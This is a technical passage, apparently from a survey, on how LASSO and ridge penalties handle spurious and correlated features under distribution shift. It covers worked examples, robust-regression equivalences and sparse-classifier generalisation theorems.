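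Resampling does not identify which feature is the cause. Stability selection refits the LASSO on many random halves of the data and keeps the features it selects often. When two features are nearly identical, the LASSO selects each in about half of the refits, so a strict threshold removes both. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 observations with ten measurements of one important hidden variable, ten weaker features and eighty irrelevant ones. Many of the weaker features ranked above all ten measurements, and prediction suffered. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) also reports that stability selection kept few features and predicted poorly as a result.

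Faletto and Bien count votes for the whole group and then use a weighted average of its members, which also spreads the risk from a shift. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) instead keeps a single representative, reasoning that the members of such a group are substitutable, but a cause and its copy are substitutable only while they stay correlated. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) transforms the features into uncorrelated ones before running the LASSO. This makes selection more stable, but the transformation is computed from the training correlations, which a shift may change.

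### A feature that combines several causes

A spurious feature that correlates only modestly with each cause can do more harm than one that closely tracks a single cause. For example, a clinic might record ten uncorrelated causal measurements, each with a true weight of 1, and a severity score that adds them up with some error. A second clinic uses the same column for something unrelated. The score has variance one, and its regression weight on each measurement is δ. With k measurements, the irrepresentable condition fails when kδ > 1. The measurements explain a share R² = kδ² of the score's variance, so the condition fails when this share exceeds 1/k. With ten measurements, a share just over 10% is enough, which means a correlation of just over 0.1 with each measurement.

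To find the weights after the condition fails, let b be the weight on each measurement and w the weight on the score. The optimality conditions are

1 − b − δw = λ for each measurement, and

kδ(1 − b) − w = λ for the score.

The first gives b = 1 − λ − δw. Substituting this into the second gives

w = λ(kδ − 1)/(1 − R²).

This holds as long as the measurements stay in the model. With k = 10 and δ = 0.3, the measurements explain 90% of the score's variance. At λ = 0.03, the score gets a weight of 0.6 and each measurement gets 0.79 instead of 1. One unit of weight on the score replaces 0.3 units on each of ten measurements, which adds one unit of penalty and removes three.

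The table shows the population limit at several penalties. The OOD column is for a test distribution in which the score keeps its variance but is independent of the measurements and the outcome. Both error columns are relative to the true causal weights.

| λ | Each causal weight | Spurious weight | Excess training error | Excess OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
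| 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.04 | 17.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

From λ = 0.14 up to 3, the LASSO model uses only the spurious score. This is the sparsest useful model of the training data and explains up to 90% of what the ten measurements explain, but it does worse than predicting the mean on the second clinic's data. Ridge is not much safer. At λ = 0.03, its coefficients are 0.56 for the score and 0.81 for each measurement, and its excess OOD error is 0.68.

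Zhao and Yu demonstrate the mechanism with three features and a thousand observations. The third feature is two thirds of the first, plus two thirds of the second, plus one third of an independent variable, and has no effect on the outcome. When the true weights are 2 and 3, the sum in the irrepresentable condition is 4/3. The third feature then enters the model first as the penalty decreases, and it stays in. In the population limit, its weight is 3λ once the model includes all three features. When the true weights are −2 and 3, the sum is zero and a suitable penalty removes the third feature. They attribute the failure to the LASSO shrinking the causal weights too much.

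In Zhao and Yu's simulations, the condition failed more often when more of the features were causal. They drew random covariance matrices and took all causal weights to be positive. With 32 features, the condition held in 83% of draws when four were causal and in 1.3% when sixteen were. With 256 features, 64 of them causal, it held in none of a thousand draws. Random matrices may be a poor guide to real data, but Zhao and Yu's sufficient conditions are also strict. One requires every correlation to be smaller than 1/(2k − 1), which is about 0.05 for ten causal features.

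Large correlations are not always a problem. If every pair of features has the same positive correlation r, the sum is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), which is below 1 for any r below 1. With ten causal features and r = 0.9, it is 0.99. The causal features are then so similar that each δ is small, and a spurious feature has little advantage over any one of them. The severity score is dangerous because it combines unrelated causes. In Gauraha and Parui's example, which has the same structure, a fifth feature is equally correlated with four uncorrelated causal features, and the condition holds only if that correlation is below one quarter.

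The condition can also fail on noise-free physical data. In *Sparsistent Model Discovery*, Tod, Both and Kusters (2021) tried to recover the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, from an exact solution. They offered the LASSO twelve candidate terms. Two belong in the equation, but one of them is highly correlated with a term that does not. The absolute values of the regression weights in the condition added up to 1.69, and the LASSO selected the wrong term at every penalty.

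More data eventually reduces this kind of error, unlike the error from hidden causes. The spurious weight in the clinic example is 20λ, so if λ is set at the noise level, both shrink as the sample grows. Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data*, prove more generally that even when the irrepresentable condition fails, the LASSO's weights converge to the true ones under weaker limits on correlation. Falsely selected features therefore end up with very small weights.

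Convergence can be slow, though. With noise of variance one and eleven features, the noise-level penalty for a thousand observations is λ = 0.069, and the shrinkage alone produces an excess OOD error of 4.3. At a hundred thousand observations, this error falls to 0.04. Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, has an expected excess error of about 0.03 at a thousand observations, because sampling noise is the only source of that error.

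### An effect of the outcome

For the stand-in and the severity score, least squares finds the causal weights given enough data. It cannot when the spurious feature is an effect of the outcome, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' example. With σ² set to 1, that example becomes y = x + ε and s = y + η, where x, ε and η are independent with variance 1, so s has variance 3. Least squares then gives a weight of ½ to both the cause x and the effect s.

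Without standardising, the LASSO formula gives

b_x = ½ − λ and b_s = ½

until λ reaches ½. The whole cost of the penalty falls on the cause. The penalty directly lowers both weights, but the effect contains the cause, so as the cause's weight falls, the effect takes over part of its work, and in this example the two changes to its own weight cancel exactly. At λ = ½ the cause leaves the model. After that, the effect's weight is (2 − λ)/3, which reaches zero at λ = 2.

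Suppose the effect keeps its variance at test time but becomes independent of everything else. The excess error is then (1 − b_x)² + 3b_s², which is 1 for least squares. Under the LASSO it rises to 1.75 at λ = ½, then declines to 1 at λ = 2, where the model is empty and predicts the mean. No LASSO penalty does better than least squares. Ridge does slightly better when the penalty is very strong, with an error of 0.92 at λ = 8, because it shrinks the effect's coefficient without ever removing the cause from the model.

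Standardising the features changes the LASSO path but not the order in which the weights reach zero. On the standardised scale, the least-squares weights are 0.5 for the cause and 0.87 for the effect, and the correlation between the two features is 0.58. The LASSO subtracts λ/1.58 from both weights, so the cause's smaller weight reaches zero first, at λ = 0.79. The effect's weight now shrinks too, which at first modestly reduces the excess error. The error is 0.93 at λ = 0.29, compared with 1 for least squares, but it rises to 1.13 by the time the cause's weight reaches zero.

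The effect's weight would reach zero first only if the effect were a noisier record of the outcome. If η has variance τ², the standardised weights are τ²/(1 + τ²) for the cause and √(2 + τ²)/(1 + τ²) for the effect. The effect has the smaller weight when τ² exceeds 2, which is also when it correlates less with the outcome than the cause does.

Under the theorems on the irrepresentable condition, a model that retains an effect of the outcome as a predictor is correct. Meinshausen and Bühlmann define a variable's neighbours as those with non-zero weights in its best linear prediction from all the others, so the outcome's neighbours include its effects as well as its causes.

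### Can either penalty guarantee a smaller spurious weight?

Hong and colleagues try to answer this in general, for a linear model with known causes, unknown causes and shortcuts. Their first proposition is that ridge guarantees a smaller weight on the shortcut than a model without a penalty has, but the LASSO does not.

In their counterexample for the LASSO, the shortcut is identical to an unidentified cause. Without a penalty, a common choice is to split the weight evenly between the two, whereas the LASSO may put all of it on the shortcut. The counterexample holds, but the penalty does not force this outcome. Any split into two non-negative parts gives the same fit and the same sum of absolute weights, so setting one weight to zero is no better than the other splits, although they suggest it is the best strategy. If the combined weight is 1 without the penalty and λ = 0.1, the two weights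 must add up to 0.9, and the shortcut can have any share of that. The severity score is a stronger counterexample because its solution is unique, and in that solution the LASSO raises a spurious weight from 0 to 0.6.

The claim about ridge is wrong for individual features. For the stand-in with a correlation of 0.9, ridge raises the weight from 0 to 0.225. In their proof, Hong and colleagues rotate the features into uncorrelated combinations and show that ridge shrinks the weight on each combination. Their error is to then treat those weights as if they belonged to the original features.

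With two features, the combinations are their sum, which has a variance of 1.9 per unit of squared weight, and their difference, which has 0.1. The least-squares weights of 1 on the causal feature and 0 on the spurious one correspond to ½ on the sum and ½ on the difference, so the spurious weight is ½ − ½ = 0. At λ = 0.1, ridge multiplies the first part by 1.9/2.0 and the second by 0.1/0.2, leaving 0.475 and 0.25. Because the parts shrink by different amounts, they no longer cancel, and the spurious weight becomes 0.475 − 0.25 = 0.225. Ridge always reduces the sum of the squared weights, but an individual weight can still grow.

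Their second proposition gives conditions for each penalty to remove a shortcut completely. It covers one known cause C, one unidentified cause U and a shortcut that combines them exactly, S = δ_c C + δ_u U. There is no noise, so many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the solution is the set with the smallest penalty. For the L1 penalty, their condition is (δ_c + δ_u − 1)/δ_c ≤ 0. When δ_c is positive, this means δ_c + δ_u ≤ 1, which is the irrepresentable condition for two causes with positive weights. Their condition for ridge cannot hold when the true weights and both δs are positive.

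Hong and colleagues then remark that standardising all the variables makes δ_c + δ_u equal to 1, so that the LASSO's condition holds automatically. This is false for independent causes. If C, U and S all have variance one, then δ_c² + δ_u² = 1, so it is the squares that sum to 1. With δs of 0.6 and 0.8, the sum of the δs is 1.4 and the condition fails. If C and U have a correlation of r, the variance of S gives

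(δ_c + δ_u)² = 1 + 2δ_cδ_u(1 − r).

For positive δs, the right-hand side exceeds 1 unless the causes are perfectly correlated. Standardising therefore guarantees that the condition fails for this kind of shortcut.

The perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights can do worse out of distribution than predicting the mean. Suppose both causes, C and U, have a true weight of 1 and the δs are 0.6 and 0.8. This fit then gives C a weight of 0.25, U a weight of 0 and the shortcut a weight of 1.25. The sum is 1.5, compared with 2 for the true model. If the shortcut becomes independent of both causes at test time, the excess error is 3.1, compared with 2 for predicting the mean.

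### Repairs

The best-known response to the LASSO's arbitrary choices is the elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the L1 penalty. Freijeiro-González, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga (2020), in *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection*, list it with ridge among the methods that relieve the problem. The elastic net divides the weight equally between identical features, which halves the average error when one of them is a spurious copy. The ridge penalty does harm when the LASSO would have excluded the stand-in. With both penalties at 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, the elastic net gives the cause a weight of 0.675 and the stand-in 0.175. Its excess OOD error is 0.14, compared with 0.01 for the LASSO.

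The adaptive LASSO addresses the excessive shrinkage instead. Zou (2006), in *The adaptive lasso and its oracle properties*, derived a necessary condition for the LASSO to select the right features and proposed the adaptive version for cases where the LASSO fails. The method starts with an initial estimate of every weight, such as the least-squares estimate, and penalises each feature in inverse proportion to the size of its estimate. Features with large initial weights shrink little, while those with weights near zero are penalised very strongly. In the severity-score example, the method excludes the score if its initial weight is below about a third. With a thousand observations and noise of variance one, the least-squares weight on the score typically differs from zero by only 0.1, so the method will usually work.

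The LASSO with adaptive penalties needs a good initial estimate. In Tod and colleagues' shallow-water example, adaptive penalties reduced the sum from 1.69 to almost zero, and the method recovered the right equation. On data from a second equation with 1% added noise, the sum was 1.38 for the ordinary LASSO and 1.77 with adaptive penalties, so neither method could separate the right terms from the wrong ones.

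The adaptive LASSO can fail even with unlimited data when a feature is an effect of the outcome, because the initial estimate for that feature is then large. In the standardised example, the initial weights are 0.5 for the cause and 0.87 for the effect, so the cause is penalised more strongly. The cause's weight falls by 2λ, reaching zero at λ = 0.25, while the effect keeps its full least-squares weight. This cancels the small gain from standardising.

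A fix that works when the spurious feature is an effect of the target requires outside knowledge. Hong and colleagues' main set-up uses such knowledge by exempting known causes from the penalty. If the cause x is exempt in the unstandardised example, the weights become (1 + λ)/2 for the cause and (1 − λ)/2 for the effect. The excess error is (1 − λ)², which falls steadily as λ increases and reaches zero at λ = 1. At that point the effect leaves the model and the cause has its true weight.

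The exemption is most useful when only some of the causes are known, because anyone who knew them all could discard the other features. The penalty no longer shrinks an exempt feature's weight, so there is no gap for a spurious feature to fill, and the exempt feature adds nothing to the sum in the irrepresentable condition. If the clinic knows that seven of its ten measurements are causal and exempts them, the sum for the severity score drops from 3 to 0.9, and the score stays out of the model.

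## Which distribution shifts a small L1 norm guards against

By keeping the sum of the absolute weights small, the LASSO protects a model against certain shifts, whichever features are spurious. Suppose each feature x_j moves by an amount δ_j at test while the outcome stays the same. (In the previous section, δ stood for regression weights.) The prediction then changes by

bᵀδ = b₁δ₁ + b₂δ₂ + …

How large this change becomes depends on how the features move together.

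### Matching the penalty to the shift

If every feature can move by up to τ in either direction, the change in the prediction is largest when each δ_j has size τ and the same sign as its weight. The change is then τ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …), and its square is τ² times the squared L1 norm. If the moves are random and independent, with mean zero and variance τ², their contributions partly cancel, and the expected squared change is τ² times the sum of squared weights, the quantity in the ridge penalty. If a single unknown feature moves by up to τ, the squared change is at most τ² times the largest squared weight.

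In this example, a model's weights on ten interchangeable features must sum to 1. The model can put all the weight on one feature or 0.1 on each. The table shows the squared change in the prediction, in units of τ².

| Shift | All weight on one feature | Weight spread over ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature moves by up to τ, worst case | 1 | 1 |
| Independent random moves, average | 1 | 0.1 |
| Random moves with pairwise correlation 0.5, average | 1 | 0.55 |
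| One unknown feature moves by up to τ, worst case | 1 | 0.01 |

Suppose ten features are nearly identical, and one model puts a weight of 1 on a single feature while another puts 0.1 on each. Both models have an L1 norm of 1, so the LASSO penalty favours neither, and the choice between them is often close to arbitrary. The ridge penalty is ten times smaller for the model that spreads its weight. That model is safer if the features fail separately, but spreading the weight gives no protection if a laboratory's new machine inflates all ten readings by the same amount.

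### Regression against disturbed features

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, turned the first row of the table into an exact equivalence. Write each feature's n training values as a column, and let a disturbance change every column by an amount whose root mean square is at most τ. Now choose the weights that minimise the root mean squared error under the worst such disturbance. The theorem states that these weights minimise

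√(mean (y − bᵀx)²) + τ · (|b₁| + |b₂| + …).

This is the square-root LASSO, named for its use of the square root of the mean squared error. In the original statement, each feature can have its own bound, which becomes the penalty rate on that feature's weight.

Let r be the column of residuals for some weights b, and s its root mean square. Disturbing the features by columns D₁, D₂, … changes the residuals to r − b₁D₁ − b₂D₂ − …. By the triangle inequality, the root mean square of this column is at most s + τ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …). The disturbance D_j = −τ · sign(b_j) · r/s reaches that bound because it enlarges every residual by the same factor. (If all residuals are zero, any column with a root mean square of one can replace r/s.) The worst-case error therefore equals the penalised error for every b, so the same b minimises both.

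The ordinary LASSO gives the same weights as the square-root form when λ = τs, where s is the root mean squared error of the solution. This follows from the optimality conditions, because the covariance between the residual and each feature in the model has size λ under the ordinary LASSO and τs under the square-root form. If s is 1, the ordinary LASSO with λ = 0.1 gives the best protection against disturbances of up to a tenth of a standard deviation in every feature.

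The equivalence also explains why the LASSO drops features. Cancelling a covariance of c between a feature and the residual takes a disturbance of at least |c|/s. This is within the bound τ exactly when |c| is at most λ, which is the LASSO's condition for leaving the feature out. Xu and colleagues write that a feature must be "relevant under all allowable perturbations" to keep a non-zero weight. A dropped feature can change without affecting the error, as in the theorem by Aaronson and colleagues on sparse classifiers. A strong spurious feature stays in, because no disturbance within the bound can make it irrelevant.

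Other limits on the disturbance lead to other penalties. If the squared sizes of the column disturbances must add up to at most τ², the penalty is τ times the L2 norm of the weights, a result El Ghaoui and Lebret published in 1997. If the sizes, rather than their squares, must add up to at most τ, the penalty is τ times the largest absolute weight. Ribeiro (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, studied disturbances with a separate limit for each observation. Training against these disturbances can also be equivalent to the LASSO or ridge when there are fewer features than observations and the features are distributed symmetrically around zero.

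The LASSO can be unstable when the set of observations changes, even though it protects against disturbed features. Xu and colleagues construct data in which every feature has a copy that is identical in all observations but one. That observation has an outcome of zero and zeros for all the original features, but not for the copies. Putting all the weight on the originals is optimal when the observation is included. If it is removed, putting all the weight on the copies is equally good, and the prediction for the removed observation can be badly wrong however large the sample size n is. Under ridge, the effect of deleting one observation shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

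### Nearby distributions

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, extend the equivalence from disturbed data to whole distributions. They measure the distance between two distributions by the cheapest way of moving probability from one to the other, much as one might price the moving of earth between two heaps. In the version that produces the L1 penalty, moving a case costs the square of its largest feature change, and changing its outcome costs infinitely much. Among all distributions within an average cost of τ² of the training data, the highest mean squared error is

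(√(mean (y − bᵀx)²) + τ · (|b₁| + |b₂| + …))².

This is the square of the previous expression, so the square-root LASSO minimises it too. Measuring the feature change by Euclidean length instead gives a ridge-type penalty.

A guarantee for every distribution within some distance protects only against shifts within that distance, which is usually small. Blanchet and colleagues choose it to cover sampling error, making it just large enough that, with a chosen probability, the true weights are optimal for some distribution within it. The resulting τ shrinks roughly as √(log p / n) for p features, like the noise-level penalty, whereas the difference between two hospitals does not shrink with more data.

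The guarantee also covers only faulty readings, because changing an outcome has infinite cost. If a blood-pressure cuff starts to read too high, the feature rises but the outcome stays the same. If the patients' blood pressure really is higher, the outcome also changes, by βᵀδ, and the model's error changes by (β − b)ᵀδ. Suppose the true weight is 1, the fitted weight is 0.9 and the feature rises by 2. With a faulty cuff, the fitted model's error changes by 1.8 and the true model's by 2. With a real rise, the changes are 0.2 and 0. Shrinking the weight therefore helps against faulty readings but hurts when a cause really changes, as it did with the drug dose that barely varied in training.

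The conflict grows with the size of the shift. The safest weights approach zero as faulty readings get worse, but they approach β as real changes get larger, because any difference between b and β multiplies the change. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that, in linear models, the causal weights are the only ones that minimise the worst-case error if the shifts create unbounded variation in every direction of the features. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) proposes using this property to think about causality itself. Other weights can have a lower worst-case error only if the shifts stay within a limited range, and *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) calls the choice of that range central to the approach.

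### Many spurious features that fail separately

In the ten-feature example, a model that spreads its weight does better when the features fail independently. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to spurious features. They argue that a model is safer with many different spurious features than with a few, because the features rarely fail together.

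Their theory concerns classification into three classes. Invariant features always indicate the right class. Spurious features do so in training, but at test each one fails with probability p, independently of the others, and then indicates one of the three classes at random. A model gives a class one point for each feature that indicates it and predicts the class with the most points. In the main example, two models each use two invariant and three spurious features, with none in common, and an ensemble adds up their points. At p = 0.9, each model is wrong 13.5% of the time and the ensemble 2.7%, which agrees with their simulations. (The formula they print for a single model's error, p³/9, would give 8.1%. Counting the cases directly, with ties split evenly, gives 5p³/27, or 13.5%.)

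This example does not show that the extra spurious features helped, because the ensemble also has twice as many invariant features. Adding only the second model's two invariant features to the first would give the right class at least four points and any other class at most three, so there would be no errors at all. Adding only the three spurious features would raise the error from 13.5% to 19.4%. The general formula points the same way. For k invariant and m spurious features, accuracy rises with

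((1 − p)m + k) / √m.

With k fixed, this falls as m grows until m reaches k/(1 − p), which is 20 in the example. Beyond that point, adding spurious features helps, because at p = 0.9 each feature indicates the right class 40% of the time and each wrong class only 30%. A model with no spurious features is still the best.

The image experiment by Lin and colleagues is better evidence for their argument. They surrounded handwritten digits with 32 patches whose colours each matched the digit perfectly in training. At test time, each patch took a random colour with probability p. At p = 0.8, two small neural networks trained from different random starting points were 48.6% and 49.3% accurate, and their ensemble reached 55.3%. In a further experiment, an ensemble of sixteen networks reached 64.9%.

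When all 32 patches carried the same information, making them effectively one spurious feature, accuracy stayed at about 28% with either one network or sixteen. A model that looked only at the colour would be right 28% of the time, so these networks apparently ignored the shape of the digit. This suggests the gain with 32 separate patches came from pooling spurious features that were still partly right at test time. Pooling could not have helped if the patches had lost all connection with the digit.

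The theory was meant to explain why averaging the weights of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text, with those of a version fine-tuned on the ImageNet photo collection gives good accuracy on unusual images. Across five shifted versions of ImageNet, the pre-trained model averaged 58.1%, the fine-tuned one 53.8% and the averaged one 63.0%. The averaged model was also right on many images that both of the others got wrong. Lin and colleagues use a brown dog on grass to illustrate how this can happen. One model uses shape and background, and scores "dog" at 0.4 and "cow" at 0.6. The other uses shape and fur, and scores "dog" at 0.4 and "camel" at 0.6. Averaging the scores gives 0.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for each of the others, so "dog" ranks first. These results are averages over many possible failures, and Lin and colleagues accept that an ensemble that relies on spurious features may still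 fail in the worst case.

Later work supports ensembles more clearly than it supports this explanation of why they work. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shares some authors with the earlier paper but explains the gain without spurious features. It models fine-tuning as linear regression with more features than observations. In this model, fine-tuning overfits noisy data, and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pre-trained ones reduces the resulting variance. On a ten-point test of instruction-following, the language model Llama-3-8B scored 5.68 after ordinary fine-tuning, 5.84 with an L2 penalty, and 5.96 with both the penalty and averaging.

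*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ensembles of small language models do better out of distribution than larger single models. Training only on difficult examples to create diversity worked less well. It either found the same solutions as ensembles with random starting points or ran into spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests diversity in the training data instead. Fine-tuning two vision-language models on more kinds of spurious correlation raised their accuracy on unseen kinds but lowered it on ordinary images.

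### Why a reversed correlation is not a small disturbance

A feature can lose its connection to the outcome without any change in its mean or variance, but its values in individual cases may have to change a lot. If a feature with variance one changes sign, the root mean square change is 2. A smaller change may have a similar effect, but its size depends on how strongly the feature and outcome are correlated. With normally distributed data, removing a correlation of 0.1 while keeping the variance requires a change of about 0.1, and reversing it requires 0.2. For a correlation of 0.9, the required changes are 1.06 and 1.8.

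The LASSO cannot provide that much protection. When all features have variance one, a feature's covariance with the outcome never exceeds the outcome's standard deviation. Any τ of 1 or more therefore sets every weight to zero.

The severity score example from the previous section used a more usual penalty, λ = 0.1. The LASSO gave the score a weight of 2 and cut each of the ten causal weights from 1 to 0.3. The L1 norm is 5, half that of the true weights, so this model is less sensitive to small errors in all the features. With noise of variance one, its root mean squared error in training is 1.22, which makes τ about 0.08. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 1.63 if no feature moves by more than τ.

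At the second clinic, the score is no longer linked to the measurements or the outcome. To break those links, the score has to shift by at least 1.17 standard deviations, about fourteen times τ. The model's error then rises to 3.15, compared with 1 for the true weights.

Training against small disturbances can increase a model's reliance on spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, simulated linear regression with two causal features and three spurious ones that correlate with both. Raising the limit on the disturbance's Euclidean length, which matches a ridge-type penalty, shifted weight onto the spurious features. Raising a limit on the sum of its absolute changes did the same. In both cases, using more features forces the worst-case disturbance to divide a limited total size among them. When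 each feature had its own limit, which matches the L1 penalty, spurious features gained weight only if their scale was larger than that of the causal features.

The irrepresentable condition explains this exception. When the data are normally distributed, Moayeri and colleagues' training objective increases with both the mean squared error and the L1 norm, so its solution is always a LASSO solution for some λ. In one of their settings, if both true weights are positive, the sum in the condition is 0.35 for each spurious feature, and all three stay out of the model. Moayeri and colleagues tripled the scale of the spurious features, which raises the sum to 1.05 and allows them to enter. The severity score can enter without rescaling because its sum is already 3.

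They then changed the correlations at random in the test data. Models that used all five features were consistently more vulnerable to this than models restricted to the two causal ones, even when the larger model had the lower error before the shift. Similarly, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites two earlier neural network studies in which robustness to small, deliberately chosen disturbances did not carry over to distribution shift.

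## General theorems on sparse models under distribution shift

A small L1 norm limits how much a linear model's predictions can change when every feature shifts slightly. Using few features protects against a different kind of shift, because the features a model ignores can change by any amount without affecting its predictions. Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea for binary classifiers, linear or not. Pathak and Ma prove a less encouraging result for the LASSO when a feature it needs becomes more variable.

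### Green, grue and the choice of features

Aaronson and colleagues start from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. A thing is "grue" if it is green until the start of 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but they predict different colours from 2030 on.

In this model, each observation has two features, the time t and a variable e that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The task is to output 1 for green and 0 for blue. The green rule always outputs e, while the grue rule outputs e before 2030 and 1 − e from then on. Both rules fit all the data so far, but the green rule uses one feature and the grue rule uses two, so a learner that prefers fewer features picks the green rule.

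Goodman answered appeals to simplicity by imagining people whose basic colour words were "grue" (green until 2030, then blue) and "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green). For them, "green" would be the complicated word, meaning grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards. The same objection applies to the model. If the feature e is replaced with one that equals e before 2030 and 1 − e afterwards, the grue rule needs one feature and the green rule needs two. Aaronson and colleagues take the features as given because, they argue, experience always arrives through distinguished channels such as sight and hearing. But the features in a dataset are whatever columns somebody decided to record.

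### The theorem and its proof

A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the p features. Suppose a k-sparse rule f gives the right label in every case, both in training and at test. Given about

(d + k log p)/ε

training examples, the following holds with high probability. Every k-sparse rule h that labels all the examples correctly has an error rate of at most ε on any test distribution in which the features used by f or h have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features may change arbitrarily. Here ε is an error rate, not the noise, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules on k fixed features can label in every possible way. For linear rules, d is k + 1. The formula omits a constant and a logarithmic factor. (Aaronson and colleagues write n for the number of features and m for the number of examples.)

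The first half of the proof concerns only the training distribution. When all features are binary, a counting argument is enough. A rule with an error rate above ε labels all n independent examples correctly with probability below exp(−εn). With N possible rules, the probability that any such rule labels every example correctly is below N · exp(−εn), so (log N + log(1/δ))/ε examples keep it below δ. For k = 3 and a thousand features, there are 166 million ways to choose the features and 256 rules for each choice, so about 550 examples are enough when ε and δ are both 5%. A million features would require only about 960 examples, because the bound grows with log N.

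Continuous features allow infinitely many rules, so the VC dimension replaces log N. Searching over all sets of k features raises the VC dimension from d to at most 4d + 10k log p.

Let A be the set of features that f or h uses, at most 2k in all. Whether h makes a mistake on a case depends only on that case's values for the features in A. If those values have the same joint distribution at test as in training, h has the same error rate on both distributions.

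Older bounds for shifted data, which Shai Ben-David and others developed starting in 2006, depend on how well the hypothesis class can distinguish training data from test data. Aaronson and colleagues point out that such bounds can become useless when a single irrelevant pixel is red in the training data and yellow in the test data, because a rule based on that pixel separates the two perfectly.

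### Consistent rules that fail

The condition has to include the features of h as well as those of f. Aaronson and colleagues give an example in which the correct label is x₁, and x₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule x₁ XOR x₂, which outputs 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1, labels every training example correctly. If x₂ is 1 throughout the test data, this rule is always wrong, even though the distribution of x₁ is unchanged.

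Restricting the search to one feature would exclude the XOR rule. The LASSO would also give x₂ a coefficient of zero, because a constant has no covariance with the outcome. Suppose instead that x₂ equals x₁ in training and is unrelated to it at test time. The rules "x₁" and "x₂" are then equally sparse and fit the training data equally well, so a preference for sparsity doesn't favour either one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the joint distribution of x₁ and x₂ has changed.

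A preference for sparsity can even lead to the wrong rule. If the label is the majority vote of eleven features, and a spurious feature matches that vote on every training example, the sparsest rule that fits the data uses only the spurious feature. The clinic's severity score is an example of the same problem in regression.

With unlabelled test data, a user can check whether the features in h have the same distribution as in training. But the theorem also requires the joint distribution of the features in h and the features in f to stay the same, and nobody can check that without knowing which features f uses.

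### Partial overlap and noisy labels

Two distributions rarely agree exactly, so Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for partial overlap. It considers all events that depend only on the features in A and have a test probability of at least ε. The number r is a lower bound on the ratio of training probability to test probability across these events. If the model uses age, and patients over eighty make up 2% of the training data and 20% of the test data, r is at most 0.1.

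A rule with a test error of at least ε must then have a training error of at least rε. To rule it out, the learner needs enough data to detect a training error of rε, which takes about 1/r times as many examples. For r = 0.1, the learner needs about 5,500 examples instead of 550. If more than a fraction ε of the test cases are of a kind that never occurred in training, r is zero and no amount of training data is enough.

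Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, prove that simplicity can also help when the features in use shift. Their models sum two functions, each of a different group of features. If the first function comes from a simpler class than the second, the model is more resilient to large shifts in the first group, because the complexity of the second function has little effect on how fast the fit recovers the first function. The result concerns the two function classes and does not depend on the number of features.

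The theorem for noisy labels drops the assumption that a perfect rule exists. Let f* be the k-sparse rule with the lowest sum of training and test error, and call this sum J. If h is the k-sparse rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples, its test error is at most

(opt + J)/r + ε,

where opt is the lowest training error that any k-sparse rule can achieve. The argument is short. At test, h is wrong only if f* is wrong or the two disagree. In training, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their training errors add up to. Disagreement depends only on the features in A, so it is at most 1/r times as common at test, apart from events rarer than ε.

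For example, suppose a rule that predicts rain from umbrellas has the lowest training error, 5%, and a rule that predicts it from clouds has an error of 10% in both training and test. With r = 1, the umbrella rule's test error is at most 25% plus ε. This holds even if umbrellas become a worse guide to rain, as long as the joint distribution of umbrellas and clouds stays the same, which it would not if people stopped carrying umbrellas. At r = ½, the bound is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Noisy labels raise the required sample size from order 1/(rε) to order 1/(r²ε²), which is roughly twenty times as many examples when r is 1 and ε is 5%.

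### From features to directions

Ordinary sparsity depends on the coordinates. If heat loss depends on the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the rule needs two features when the columns are the two temperatures, but only one when they are the average and the difference. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to subspace juntas, rules that depend on x only through k weighted sums of the features. The proof is almost unchanged. The training and test distributions must now agree on the subspace spanned by the weighted sums in f and h, but may differ in all other directions.

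Extending the result from coordinates to directions requires more data. There are finitely many ways to choose k features but infinitely many directions, and even a very simple rule can become impossible to learn. For example, a single fixed pattern of alternating stripes on a line, labelled 0 and 1, has a VC dimension of zero because it contains only one rule. If the learner may choose the direction in which the stripes run, the VC dimension becomes infinite. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this by considering only rules built from a fixed number of polynomial inequalities. The required sample size then grows in proportion to p, rather than log p as with coordinate sparsity.

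They use an example to show that this growth is unavoidable. The example also shows a limit on what the extension can do for linear models. A linear classifier depends on x only through the single sum bᵀx, so it is a one-dimensional subspace junta however many of its weights are non-zero. A preference for low dimension therefore does not favour sparse weights over dense ones.

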